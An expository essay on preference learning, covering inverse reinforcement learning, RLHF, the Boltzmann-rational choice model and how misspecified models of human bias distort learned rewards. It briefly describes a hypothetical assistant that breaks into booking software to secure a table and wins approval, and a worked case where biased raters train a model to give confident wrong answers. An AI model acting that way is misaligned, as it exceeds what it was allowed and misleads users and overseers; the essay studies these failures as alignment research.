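# Human emotions and biases in AI preference learning: noise or signal?

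## What preference learning must assume about human error

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, choose or say. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down themselves. They can define exactly what it means to win at the board game Go, but not what it means to tidy a room. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a cleaning robot that comes upon a carefully built house of cards. The instruction to clean up does not specify whether to remove the cards. Current language models can infer that the owner would probably want to keep them, but Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, sees no dependable way yet to turn that inference into the goal that a system pursues. Developers therefore still learn goals from human behaviour and feedback.

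People's behaviour reflects what they want, but also habit, false beliefs, temptation and bad temper. An algorithm that learns preferences from behaviour alone needs an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour, and that assumption determines which behaviour counts as a mistake.

### From behaviour to a goal

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. A reward function assigns the score to outcomes or actions, and a policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. Ordinarily an engineer writes the reward function and the computer searches for a policy that scores well. For a person, the reward function represents what they want. This need not be pleasure, although Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes a standard textbook that likens reward to pleasure and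 pain in animals. Someone can give a high score to finishing a marathon that hurts throughout.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. From a commuter's routes over several months, for example, it might infer how much weight the commuter gives to saving time, avoiding tolls and staying off the motorway. A machine then plans its own routes by optimising that reward function. Copying the commuter would be simpler, but the machine could then do no better than the commuter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a reward function carries over to new surroundings and that people can inspect it.

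In 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Optimality is a large assumption, because it means that whatever the person did was the best available way to get what they wanted.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements instead of their conduct. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compared pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and indicated which was better. Developers of language models use the same idea, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual steps. Developers first train a model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human choices between alternative answers and infer from those choices a reward model that can score any new answer. Finally,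 they adjust the language model until its answers score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages, and Lambert says it mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

Picking the better of two poems is easier than writing one, so RLHF can use raters who could not perform the task themselves. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out this advantage over IRL in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also observe that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

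But RLHF still needs raters who judge well. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), the method assumes that people state preferences rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. The paper also notes that newer methods model preferences the same way, though they skip the separate reward model. Dragan gives a hypothetical case in which the assumption fails. A user asks an AI system for a table at a full restaurant, and the system breaks into the booking software and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, which the learner wrongly treats as approval of the break-in.

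### One purchase, several explanations

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. Suppose that she buys a packet of cigarettes on the way home. To explain the purchase, an observer needs an account of what she wants and how her wants turn into action. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner, the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of a person's good sense and biases. Several pairings of planner and reward function are consistent with her purchase.

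A smoker who buys a packet of cigarettes may simply want it. Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* models addiction as part of a consistent plan to maximise utility over time, in which past smoking strongly raises the appeal of smoking now. On this reading, her reward function favours cigarettes and her planner works well. Alternatively, the purchase may have been a slip. She may want to quit and have a planner that usually serves that wish, but have bought this packet out of habit while distracted. This is a fair explanation for a single purchase, but a poor one if she buys a packet every day.

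The daily pattern looks more like compulsion, in which she wants to quit but her planner regularly produces the purchase anyway. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues describe tobacco dependence as a chronic condition caused by nicotine addiction. They estimate that of the 28.8 million US adults who smoked in 2022, 67.7% wanted to quit, 53.3% tried, and fewer than 10% succeeded. These figures are hard to reconcile with a simple desire to smoke, though they rely on smokers' survey answers about themselves.

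Economists have also combined the readings. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi studied cigarette consumption after US states passed tax increases but before the increases took effect, and found that smokers look ahead. They also cite strong evidence that smokers underestimate how hard quitting will be and look for ways to control themselves. Their model keeps the forward planning of Becker and Murphy and adds preferences that change as the moment of choice approaches.

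The difference matters once a machine acts on what it has learned. A shopping assistant that has inferred a want will keep the cupboard stocked with cigarettes, while one that has inferred a compulsion might suggest nicotine patches. Both could predict tomorrow's purchase equally well, so predictive accuracy can't show which inference is right. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the model of a person's mistakes "the main affair", because a perfectly accurate model of the person yields only perfect imitation, and any improvement on their conduct has to come from the error model. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that even complete knowledge of a person's policy does not determine a unique pairing of planner and reward function.

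### Noise, bias or value

Most work in IRL has treated human error as random noise, meaning deviations from the best choice that favour no particular wrong answer and average out over many observations. Suppose the smoker buys cigarettes on 340 days of the year and abstains on the other 25. A learner that allows only for noise must treat one of these groups as errors, and 340 errors in the same direction are very unlikely if she tends to choose what she prefers. It therefore infers that she prefers smoking and that the 25 days of abstinence were the errors. By her own account, she prefers not to smoke and the 340 purchases were the errors. Evans and colleagues warn of this mistake, in which a person repeatedly misses a preferred option and the learner infers that the person never preferred it.

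Treating human error as noise is sometimes good enough. Christiano accepts this assumption for narrow tasks, such as driving from one point to another, where people choose almost rationally and their errors are simple. The assumption is less suitable for broader tasks, such as designing a city or running a company.

Evans and colleagues instead model the error as a systematic bias, a deviation from a stated standard of rational choice that recurs in the same direction. More data will not remove it, so the learner has to represent it in the planner. If the planner includes a strong pull towards whatever is close at hand, the same 340 purchases could come from someone who values quitting more than smoking. A machine can then help the person quit without copying the pull into its own plans.

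Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) argue in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that we must define rationality before we can say what irrational behaviour is, and that existing definitions disagree. Perfect rationality requires always choosing the option with the highest expected value. Under Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, people with limited time and knowledge take the first option that is good enough. A shopper who buys the first decent jam on the shelf may fall short of perfect rationality but do nothing wrong by Simon's standard.

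The supposed error may also be part of what the person values. Owain Evans gave an example in an interview with Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*. You have promised to clean the house, but a friend invites you to a party and you cannot resist. You could be biased towards immediate pleasure, or you could value living for the moment. In the second case, a learner that "corrected" the choice would remove something you care about. The smoker might likewise value the cigarette break itself. Gabriel makes the related point that informed preferences, those a person would have if rational and well informed, can still include ends that harm that person. Correcting every error in the smoker's reasoning might therefore leave some of the desire to smoke.

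*Three anchorings: number, attitude and taste* uses three examples to show how similar a bias and a value can look from outside. In the first, people think of the last two digits of their social security number before pricing some chocolates, and the digits shift the price. In the other two, the seller is rude or the chocolates taste disgusting, and the post predicts a lower price. Almost everyone would call the influence of the digits a bias and the influence of taste a preference, but people would probably disagree about the rudeness. Even the judgments about digits and taste need a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a value or an error, which observing behaviour cannot supply. *Anchoring vs taste: a model* adds one explicitly before it classes anchoring as a bias and a liking for nuts as a preference.

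### Two senses of "signal"

Calling a bias or an emotion a signal can mean that it is evidence about values, which helps an observer infer what a person wants, whether or not the person values the bias or emotion itself. It can also mean that the bias or emotion is part of the person's values, so a machine should satisfy it and not remove it. Arguments for taking human irrationality seriously often move from the first claim to the second without justifying the step.

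A driving example from Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, shows how an error can reveal a preference without itself being preferred. They simulated drivers who differed in how much they liked speed. Drivers who planned well ahead behaved the same way whatever their taste for speed, so their driving gave an observer no information about it. Short-sighted drivers revealed their preference because they behaved differently from one another. One who preferred low speed merged and stayed in lane, while one who preferred high speed began to pass on the right to make some immediate progress. Neither driver has to value being short-sighted, and a machine that has learned the second driver's taste for speed has no reason to copy her overtaking.

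This works only if the observer knows about the short-sightedness. In other simulations, Chan and colleagues found that a learner could do worse by treating a systematically biased person as rational apart from noise than by ignoring the person's behaviour altogether.

A feature can be both evidence and value, as when a buyer pays more for chocolate with nuts because she likes nuts. Values can also leave little evidence in people's choices. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation. Their choices then understate what they would want if they thought they could have it.

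### Biases and emotions

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement or choice. Three recur in this literature. Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. In hyperbolic discounting, people devalue rewards steeply over short delays but less steeply over long ones, which makes them reverse their plans. For example, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) reports that this pattern fits human behaviour better than the constant discount rate that IRL research had relied on.

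These names describe patterns, and showing that a pattern is a mistake requires a separate argument. In *Reference Points as Information*, Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026) derive loss avoidance from uncertainty. A person who cannot put a value on an option can sometimes still see whether it is better or worse than a reference point, and choose on that basis. If this explanation is right, at least some loss avoidance is a sensible response to limited knowledge.

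An emotion is a felt evaluation with bodily and behavioural effects. Anger involves taking something as an offence, and *Humans interpreting humans* notes that people readily recognise it in someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch. Researchers often group emotions with biases because both can lead people away from what they planned when calm. Davey's article opens with people who say they want healthy food when relaxed but demand greasy food when stressed. A learner that sees only the meals cannot tell whether stress has distorted a stable preference or changed what the person wants to eat.

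But emotions and biases are different kinds of thing. A bias is a departure from a standard, so calling something a bias implies that it is an error by that standard. An emotion is a psychological state that may or may not suit its object, and fear of a real danger is not an error. Emotions can also be evidence against a biased choice. *Normative assumptions* names regret as one of the main reasons people attribute particular wants to themselves, generally the opposite of whatever they regret. The smoker craves a cigarette before buying it and regrets the purchase afterwards, so her two feelings evaluate the same cigarette differently. A learner that filters out emotion as noise loses both the craving and the regret, and the regret is some of the best evidence that she wants to quit.

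## The noisy-rational model and what it does with a bias

Most preference learning that treats human error as noise relies on one formula, the Boltzmann-rational model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to describe many kinds of human behaviour. In its simplest form, the probability that a person picks option c is

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

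Here C is the set of options and r(c) is the reward of option c. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets, so every option gets a positive weight and better options get larger ones. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly reward affects choice. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

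The options in C can also be implicit. When someone demonstrates a task, C contains every way they could have done it. When someone switches off a robot, C contains pressing the button and letting the robot carry on, and the press is evidence that the robot's next moves would have had a low reward. The observer has to guess C in such cases, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward less accurate.

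RLHF uses the case with two options. For answers A and B, the formula simplifies to

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta \, (r(A) - r(B)))}$$

With β set to 1, this is the 1952 Bradley-Terry model. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* applied it to clips of one to two seconds. The paper added up the predicted reward over each clip and adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted the overseers' choices. It compares these totals to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

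### Where the formula comes from

*LESS is More* (2020) traces the general rule to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice. Under the axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If a diner orders soup twice as often as salad, adding a sandwich to the menu may reduce orders of both, but the diner should still order soup twice as often as salad. Each option therefore has a fixed weight, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to that weight. Writing the weight as exp(β × reward) gives the Boltzmann formula.

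Machine learning adopted the formula in the 2000s. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) lists several groups that arrived at it for different reasons. One group, Ziebart and colleagues, developed maximum-entropy IRL in 2008. Their method assigns probabilities to routes so that, on average, the routes match the demonstrator's driving in features such as the amount of motorway. The probabilities are otherwise as spread out as possible, and entropy is the measure of that spread.

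Jeon and colleagues apply the same principle to a person who settles for an average reward that is ε below the maximum. Suppose a diner chooses among three dishes worth 2, 1 and 0, and the choices average 1.5, so ε is 0.5. The diner might alternate between the two better dishes, or order the best one three-quarters of the time and the worst one otherwise. Many other patterns have the same average, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them. To find it, we maximise the entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), while holding the average reward at 1.5 and the sum of the probabilities at one. The solution has log P(c) equal to β r(c) plus a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula again. For this diner, β is about 0.83, and the dishes get 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% of the orders. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

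This derivation deliberately adds no information about which mistakes people make. That is a sensible default for an observer who has no such information, but observers often have some. The shopper who takes the first decent jam on the shelf also settles for good enough, and her mistakes depend on the order of the jars. An observer who knows this has no reason to assume the most random pattern of mistakes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* and deny that the formula captures bounded rationality at all, because a person would need a perfect estimate of every option's reward to choose exactly in proportion to exp(β × reward).

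### The unit of reward

Suppose β is 1 and tea is worth 1 more than coffee to someone. The formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), so this person picks tea about 73% of the time. For a second person, β is 2 and the difference in worth is 0.5. The product of β and the difference is still 1, so this person also picks tea about 73% of the time. The first person has a stronger taste for tea and chooses less carefully, but we can't tell the two apart from their choices between tea and coffee, however many we observe.

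Researchers deal with this by fixing the unit. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights in the reward function to add up to one, so that sufficiently varied choices determine both the weights and the level of consistency. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) first estimates the product of β and the preference, then needs a separate estimate of β to recover the preference. The usual Bradley-Terry model leaves β out, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows is equivalent to assuming that the noise follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1.

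The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding 5 to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged. Even with a fixed zero, the data have to connect the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition, which in effect requires a chain of wins from every item to every other.

The choice of unit and zero point for rewards doesn't change how one person's options rank, but the unit matters when a system adds up rewards across people. If the system sets β to 1 for everyone, a careless person's strong preference counts the same as a careful person's mild one.

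### How a shared bias becomes a preference

Suppose raters compare a correct answer in plain language with a wrong answer in a confident tone, and the tone leads 75% of them to pick the wrong one. With β = 1, the correct answer's reward minus the wrong answer's is the d that satisfies 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) = 0.25, which is −ln 3, or about −1.1. The reward model therefore scores the correct answer about 1.1 below the wrong one, and a language model trained against those scores would learn to give wrong answers in a confident tone.

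This result does not depend on why the raters chose as they did. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training brings the predicted choice rates as close as possible to the observed ones, whatever process produced the data. If some set of scores reproduces the observed rates, training with enough data finds those rates. Training does not distinguish rates that reflect quality from rates that reflect tone.

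More data only narrow the confidence interval around an estimate with the wrong sign. With 100 independent comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.55 to −0.65. With 10,000, it runs from −1.14 to −1.05.

Changing β does not help either. Setting it to 2 halves the difference to −0.55 and setting it to 0.5 doubles it to −2.2, but the wrong answer stays ahead for every positive β. Allowing for careless raters widens the gap. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumes that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make occasional mistakes however much better one clip is. Random answers then account for 5 of the 25 percentage points for the correct answer and 5 of the 75 for the wrong one. The remaining judgements favour the wrong answer by 70 to 20, so the inferred difference grows to −1.25.

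The model fits other biases as noise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that human preferences are sometimes circular because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose that 75% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer C to A. No scores can produce this pattern, because under the model the first two rates imply that 90% prefer A to C. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the fitted scores don't distinguish this strong, repeatable pattern from indifference.

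A model with a separate term for tone could still score the correct answer higher. An advantage of 1 for correctness and a pull of 2.1 towards confidence would produce the 75%, but so would an advantage of 2 and a pull of 3.1. The modeller therefore needs some other source of information about the size of the pull.

### What the errors reveal

The noisy-rational model is still much better than assuming that people never err. Under perfect rationality, the chosen option must be at least as good as all the others, so a single mistake permanently rules out the true reward function. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person choosing between two options whose rewards differ by one unit picks the worse one with a probability of 27%. A mistake therefore makes the true reward function less probable without ruling it out, and later choices can raise its probability again.

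The formula is also easy to use for comparisons, where the sum in the denominator has only two terms. For demonstrations, the sum runs over everything the person could have done, so researchers usually approximate it.

The noisy-rational model's most useful property is that the error rate indicates how strong a preference is. If β is 1, someone who picks tea 73% of the time values it 1 unit above coffee, and someone who picks it 99% of the time values it 4.6 units above. If someone always picked tea, we could infer that they prefer it but not by how much.

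Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this point for people who are still learning what they like. In their setup, an observer watches someone choose repeatedly, for example among kinds of film, and tries to infer that person's reward function. The observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed each film.

They first assume only that the viewer has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward lost per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. Under this assumption, the observer can learn very little about the viewer's reward function. A viewer who watches only thrillers from the first evening may love thrillers and get nothing from other films, or may enjoy all films equally. The behaviour is optimal under both reward functions, so any guess the observer makes will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, however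 long the observation lasts. The observer can still find a good option, because always guessing that the viewer's latest choice is the best one loses little more reward in total than the viewer's own choices do.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then assume that the viewer chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using reward estimates that converge on the true values. The observer can now recover the whole reward function from the choice frequencies after fixing its zero point. If β is 1 and the viewer watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the logarithms of the frequency ratios give thrillers a reward 0.69 higher than comedies and 1.79 higher than documentaries. The observer's average error shrinks as choices accumulate, though more slowly if the viewer rarely picks some of the options.

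The proof assumes that β is known and that the viewer's estimates end up correct. If the viewer permanently overrated thrillers, the same calculation would return the overrated values. Error rates measure the strength of a preference only if errors become rarer as the stakes rise. When habit or a confident tone causes errors, the error rate partly measures that influence.

### Adjusting β to the person and the task

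Several fixes keep the basic formula and change one part of it. The simplest is to estimate β instead of assuming it. Steering a robot through a task is harder than saying which of two attempts was better, so the same person may need a lower β for demonstrations than for comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a calibration phase. They give people a known reward function, ask for feedback based on it, and fit β to that feedback. They then use that β to infer unknown reward functions.

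In simulated grid worlds where people moved across coloured squares of differing value, the fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1 when the people were very noisy. Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. When a person chooses badly, the probability that the true reward function assigns to that choice falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so an observer who sets β too high becomes confident in the wrong reward. The true reward function remains among the best explanations of perfect choices at any β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for a newer method: a slight underestimate of β appears safer than an overestimate, though this also depends on how much data the learner has.

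Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when the person was short-sighted or judged an experience by its most intense moments. It did not help when the person was too optimistic about what would happen next, partly because the β that fitted best under one reward function did not carry over to another. Even where fitting helped, a learner with a correct model of the bias often did far better.

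A small study with seven real users gave similar results. The researchers made demonstrations difficult with slippery controls, and fitting β improved what the learner inferred from them. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The method works only if people can act on a goal that an experimenter gives them, which may be harder outside a grid world.

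Calibrating β would keep the learner from adopting the misled raters' wrong preference, but it would not teach the right one. If 75% of the time these raters pick the answer known to be worse, the best non-negative β is zero, and the learner ignores their comparisons. A negative β would reverse all their choices, including those that the confident tone had not affected. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β between comparisons, according to how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

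### Counting similar options once

Luce's axiom gives implausible probabilities when some options are nearly identical. Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or the right, and both ways are equally good. The formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If we list two more paths on the right that differ from the first by a few centimetres, there are four equally good options and the probability of going left falls to 0.25, although nothing about the person's situation has changed.

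This can lead the model to infer a preference that the walkers don't have. If half of all walkers still go left, each path on the right gets a sixth of the traffic. At β = 1, the model then infers that the left path is better by ln 3, or about 1.1, which is as large as the false preference that the confident answer produced.

*LESS is More* corrects for this by dividing each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options there are, so that three near-copies together get roughly the weight of one. To measure similarity, someone has to decide which differences between two paths a person would care about.

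### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model also treats each error as independent of the last. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows that the person wants a short walk, the Boltzmann model confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats the four earlier choices as separate accidents and can't use them to predict the next one.

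Their alternative applies the exponential formula to policies instead of single choices. A policy's initial probability is proportional to exp(β × its expected total reward), so good policies start out more likely than bad ones. Each observed action then shifts probability towards the policies that would have produced it. After four mornings on route A, policies that take route A have most of the probability, and the model predicts route A again on the fifth.

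Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the standard Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. Computer partners trained with the policy version also cooperated better with a simulated human than partners trained with the standard model.

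In these tests the researchers knew the reward, since everyone was trying to deliver soup, so a repeated detour was an error by definition. But an observer who has to infer the reward must work out whether the walker takes route A out of habit or because it passes a park. The policy model can predict route A in either case. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better reward learning, but they left testing this to future work.

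## How much a wrong model of the human distorts the learned reward

Misspecification is a mismatch between the learner's model of a person and how that person behaves. Every model of human behaviour is somewhat misspecified, so researchers have asked how much a given mismatch can distort the inferred reward function.

An IRL algorithm usually fixes its model of the planner in advance and adjusts only the reward function. If a person keeps making an error that the assumed planner would not make, the algorithm can fit the behaviour only by changing the reward or by assuming more noise. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people know all the relevant facts can't represent the false belief that the café was open, so it may infer that the person wanted a walk.

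A learned reward function can fit a person's behavior well without being the person's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that for any policy that gives every action some probability, a maximum-entropy learner can find a reward function that explains it.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it has the plan slightly wrong and mispredicts two days, it gets only 98 right. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong values. The error shows when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first model wrongly predicts that the person will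 ignore it.

Steinhardt and Evans argue that the correct account of what people are studying for won't necessarily predict better in practice. They find it reasonable to expect that it would, since the way people study usually reveals their goal, but they don't consider this decisive. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, they note, yet language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words were better at predicting the next word.

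They also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper, the effort of writing lowers her utility by 1 unit, and she waits until the last day. A learner that models her as rational apart from noise predicts that she will write the paper at once or never. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally writes it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

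More varied data may not help. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many hypothetical situations, so a standard IRL algorithm would not learn his true values even with unlimited data on what he does in them.

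### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what it means for a learner to tolerate a wrong model. Call the learner's model f and the person's real decision process g. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy. If the person's true reward function is R\*, the learner observes the policy g(R\*) and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward function R_h for which

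$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every R_h that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R\*. The definition also requires that f differs from g, that f gives equivalent answers when it is correct, and that f can produce any policy that g produces. Without that last condition, the learner might see behaviour that its model rules out.

Skalse and Abate treat R_h and R\* as equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stricter sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter sense matters if a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

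In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) apply both standards to the three usual models. The maximum-entropy model assumes that a person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, and a weight α sets the size of the bonus. They compare this to a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections, because missing a connection would be a serious problem.

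| Learner's model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, provided that every action has some probability and the best actions are the most probable in every situation | A wrong β only |
| Maximum-entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

The Boltzmann-rational model therefore tolerates much more human error than the optimality model does, but many systematic biases are still outside that tolerance. In the earlier example, a confident tone led 75% of raters to pick the wrong answer, so the better answer was no longer the one they were most likely to choose. If the tone had misled only 40% of them, the learner would still have identified the better answer but misjudged how much better it was.

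### Small errors and large distortions

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor (the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay) or to a wrong account of how actions change the environment. In 2023 this finding looked less serious than it sounds, because the definition counts any difference in the ranking as a failure. Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct parameters would give nearly correct rewards.

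Skalse and Abate's next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that this is not guaranteed. It measures the gap between two reward functions with a distance called STARC, which ignores differences that do not affect how they rank policies, including differences of scale. The distance is 0 if the two rankings are the same, 1 if they are reversed, and about 0.5 if the reward functions are unrelated. A small distance also limits regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

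The paper proves that, however small the errors in the observed policy, they can rule out any guarantee that the distance between the learned and true rewards is below its maximum of 1. This applies to every continuous model, in which small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, and so to both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models. For example, if β is 1 and someone values tea 0.01 more than coffee, they choose tea 50.25% of the time. An observer who records 49.75% wrongly infers that they value coffee 0.01 more than tea.

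Skalse and Abate concede that such faint preferences are unlikely. But requiring the reward function to have a minimum size does not solve the problem, because a function that gives every drink a reward of about 10 is large even though the differences that guide choice are tiny.

An error in the discount factor can distort strong preferences too. The following example adds numbers to the three-state environment that Skalse and Abate use to explain this. Suppose someone can stay at home or take a course that costs 9 this month and brings 10 next month. She discounts by 0.85 a month, so the course is worth 0.85 × 10 − 9 = −0.5 to her, and with β = 1 she takes it 38% of the time. The learner knows the cost but not the benefit, and assumes a discount factor of 0.95. It solves 0.95 × benefit − 9 = −0.5 and infers a benefit of about 8.9, which is too low because it underestimates her impatience.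 If 0.95 is the right factor for judging what is good for her, the course is worth 0.5, and the learner is wrong to recommend staying at home.

A closer guess would work here. If she discounts by 0.94, the course is worth 0.4 to her and the learner correctly infers that she prefers it. But the size of the delayed reward multiplies the gap between the discount factors. A course that costs 945 now and brings 1,000 later is worth −5 with a factor of 0.94 and +5 with a factor of 0.95. Large enough delayed rewards can reverse the ranking however close the two factors are. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee below a distance of 0.5, whichever discount factor we use to judge the result. Some gap is likely in practice, since published estimates of how people discount vary widely.

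The same limit applies to the environment. Suppose a step to the right on a slippery floor carries a walker straight right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so an observer can't tell them apart. On a dry floor, where the walker always moves straight, the first rewards the step and the second penalises it. People who overestimate their control over events plan as though the floor were drier than it is, and a learner that misses this has the wrong model of the environment those people are planning for.

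*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* extends the analysis to hyperbolic discounting. In its example, a gym membership costs 1, exercise takes an effort of 16 and the later benefit is 30. The person weights these successive steps by 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 and the person buys the membership. At the gym, the effort counts for the full 16 and the benefit for only 15, so the person goes home. A constant discount factor never produces such a reversal, so a learner that assumes a constant factor has to treat the unused membership as noise or as something the person wanted to own. The paper proves that observing hyperbolic discounters does not, in general, reveal enough about their rewards to identify the correct optimal policy.

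### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also start with a worst case. They measure model error by the KL divergence, which compares the person's and the model's probabilities for each action and is 0 when they match. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the reward function's true and inferred parameters.

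In the worst case described by Hong and colleagues, a person can choose any setting of a dial from 0 to 1. The person prefers low settings but hugely overvalues an interval near 1, which is so narrow that their behaviour barely differs from what the observer's model predicts. If the observer's only data point falls inside that interval, the observer infers a preference for high settings. Hong and colleagues prove that a similar construction exists for any dataset and any size of model error, and that the reward error can exceed half the largest possible value. They consider it unlikely in practice because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the observer happens to record.

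Their positive result assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely again. Under this assumption,

$$\text{expected squared reward error} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average model error}$$

where c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward parameters. Halving the model error therefore halves the ceiling on the reward error. The assumption can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give a nine-square grid in which going up is the best move when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

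For a short-sighted person, the paper shows that the model error is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the multiplier can be very large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the upper bound on the model error is about 13, whereas the divergence between tossing a coin and choosing one option 75% of the time is 0.14. The theorem gives a reason to improve models of people, but it does not show that a nearly correct model is good enough.

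The experimental results were more encouraging than this ceiling. In three grid worlds, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some underestimated that chance and others were short-sighted. The learner assumed that they were rational apart from noise and tried to infer the value of the goal. The error in its estimate rose gradually, and less than proportionally, with the error in its model of the human.

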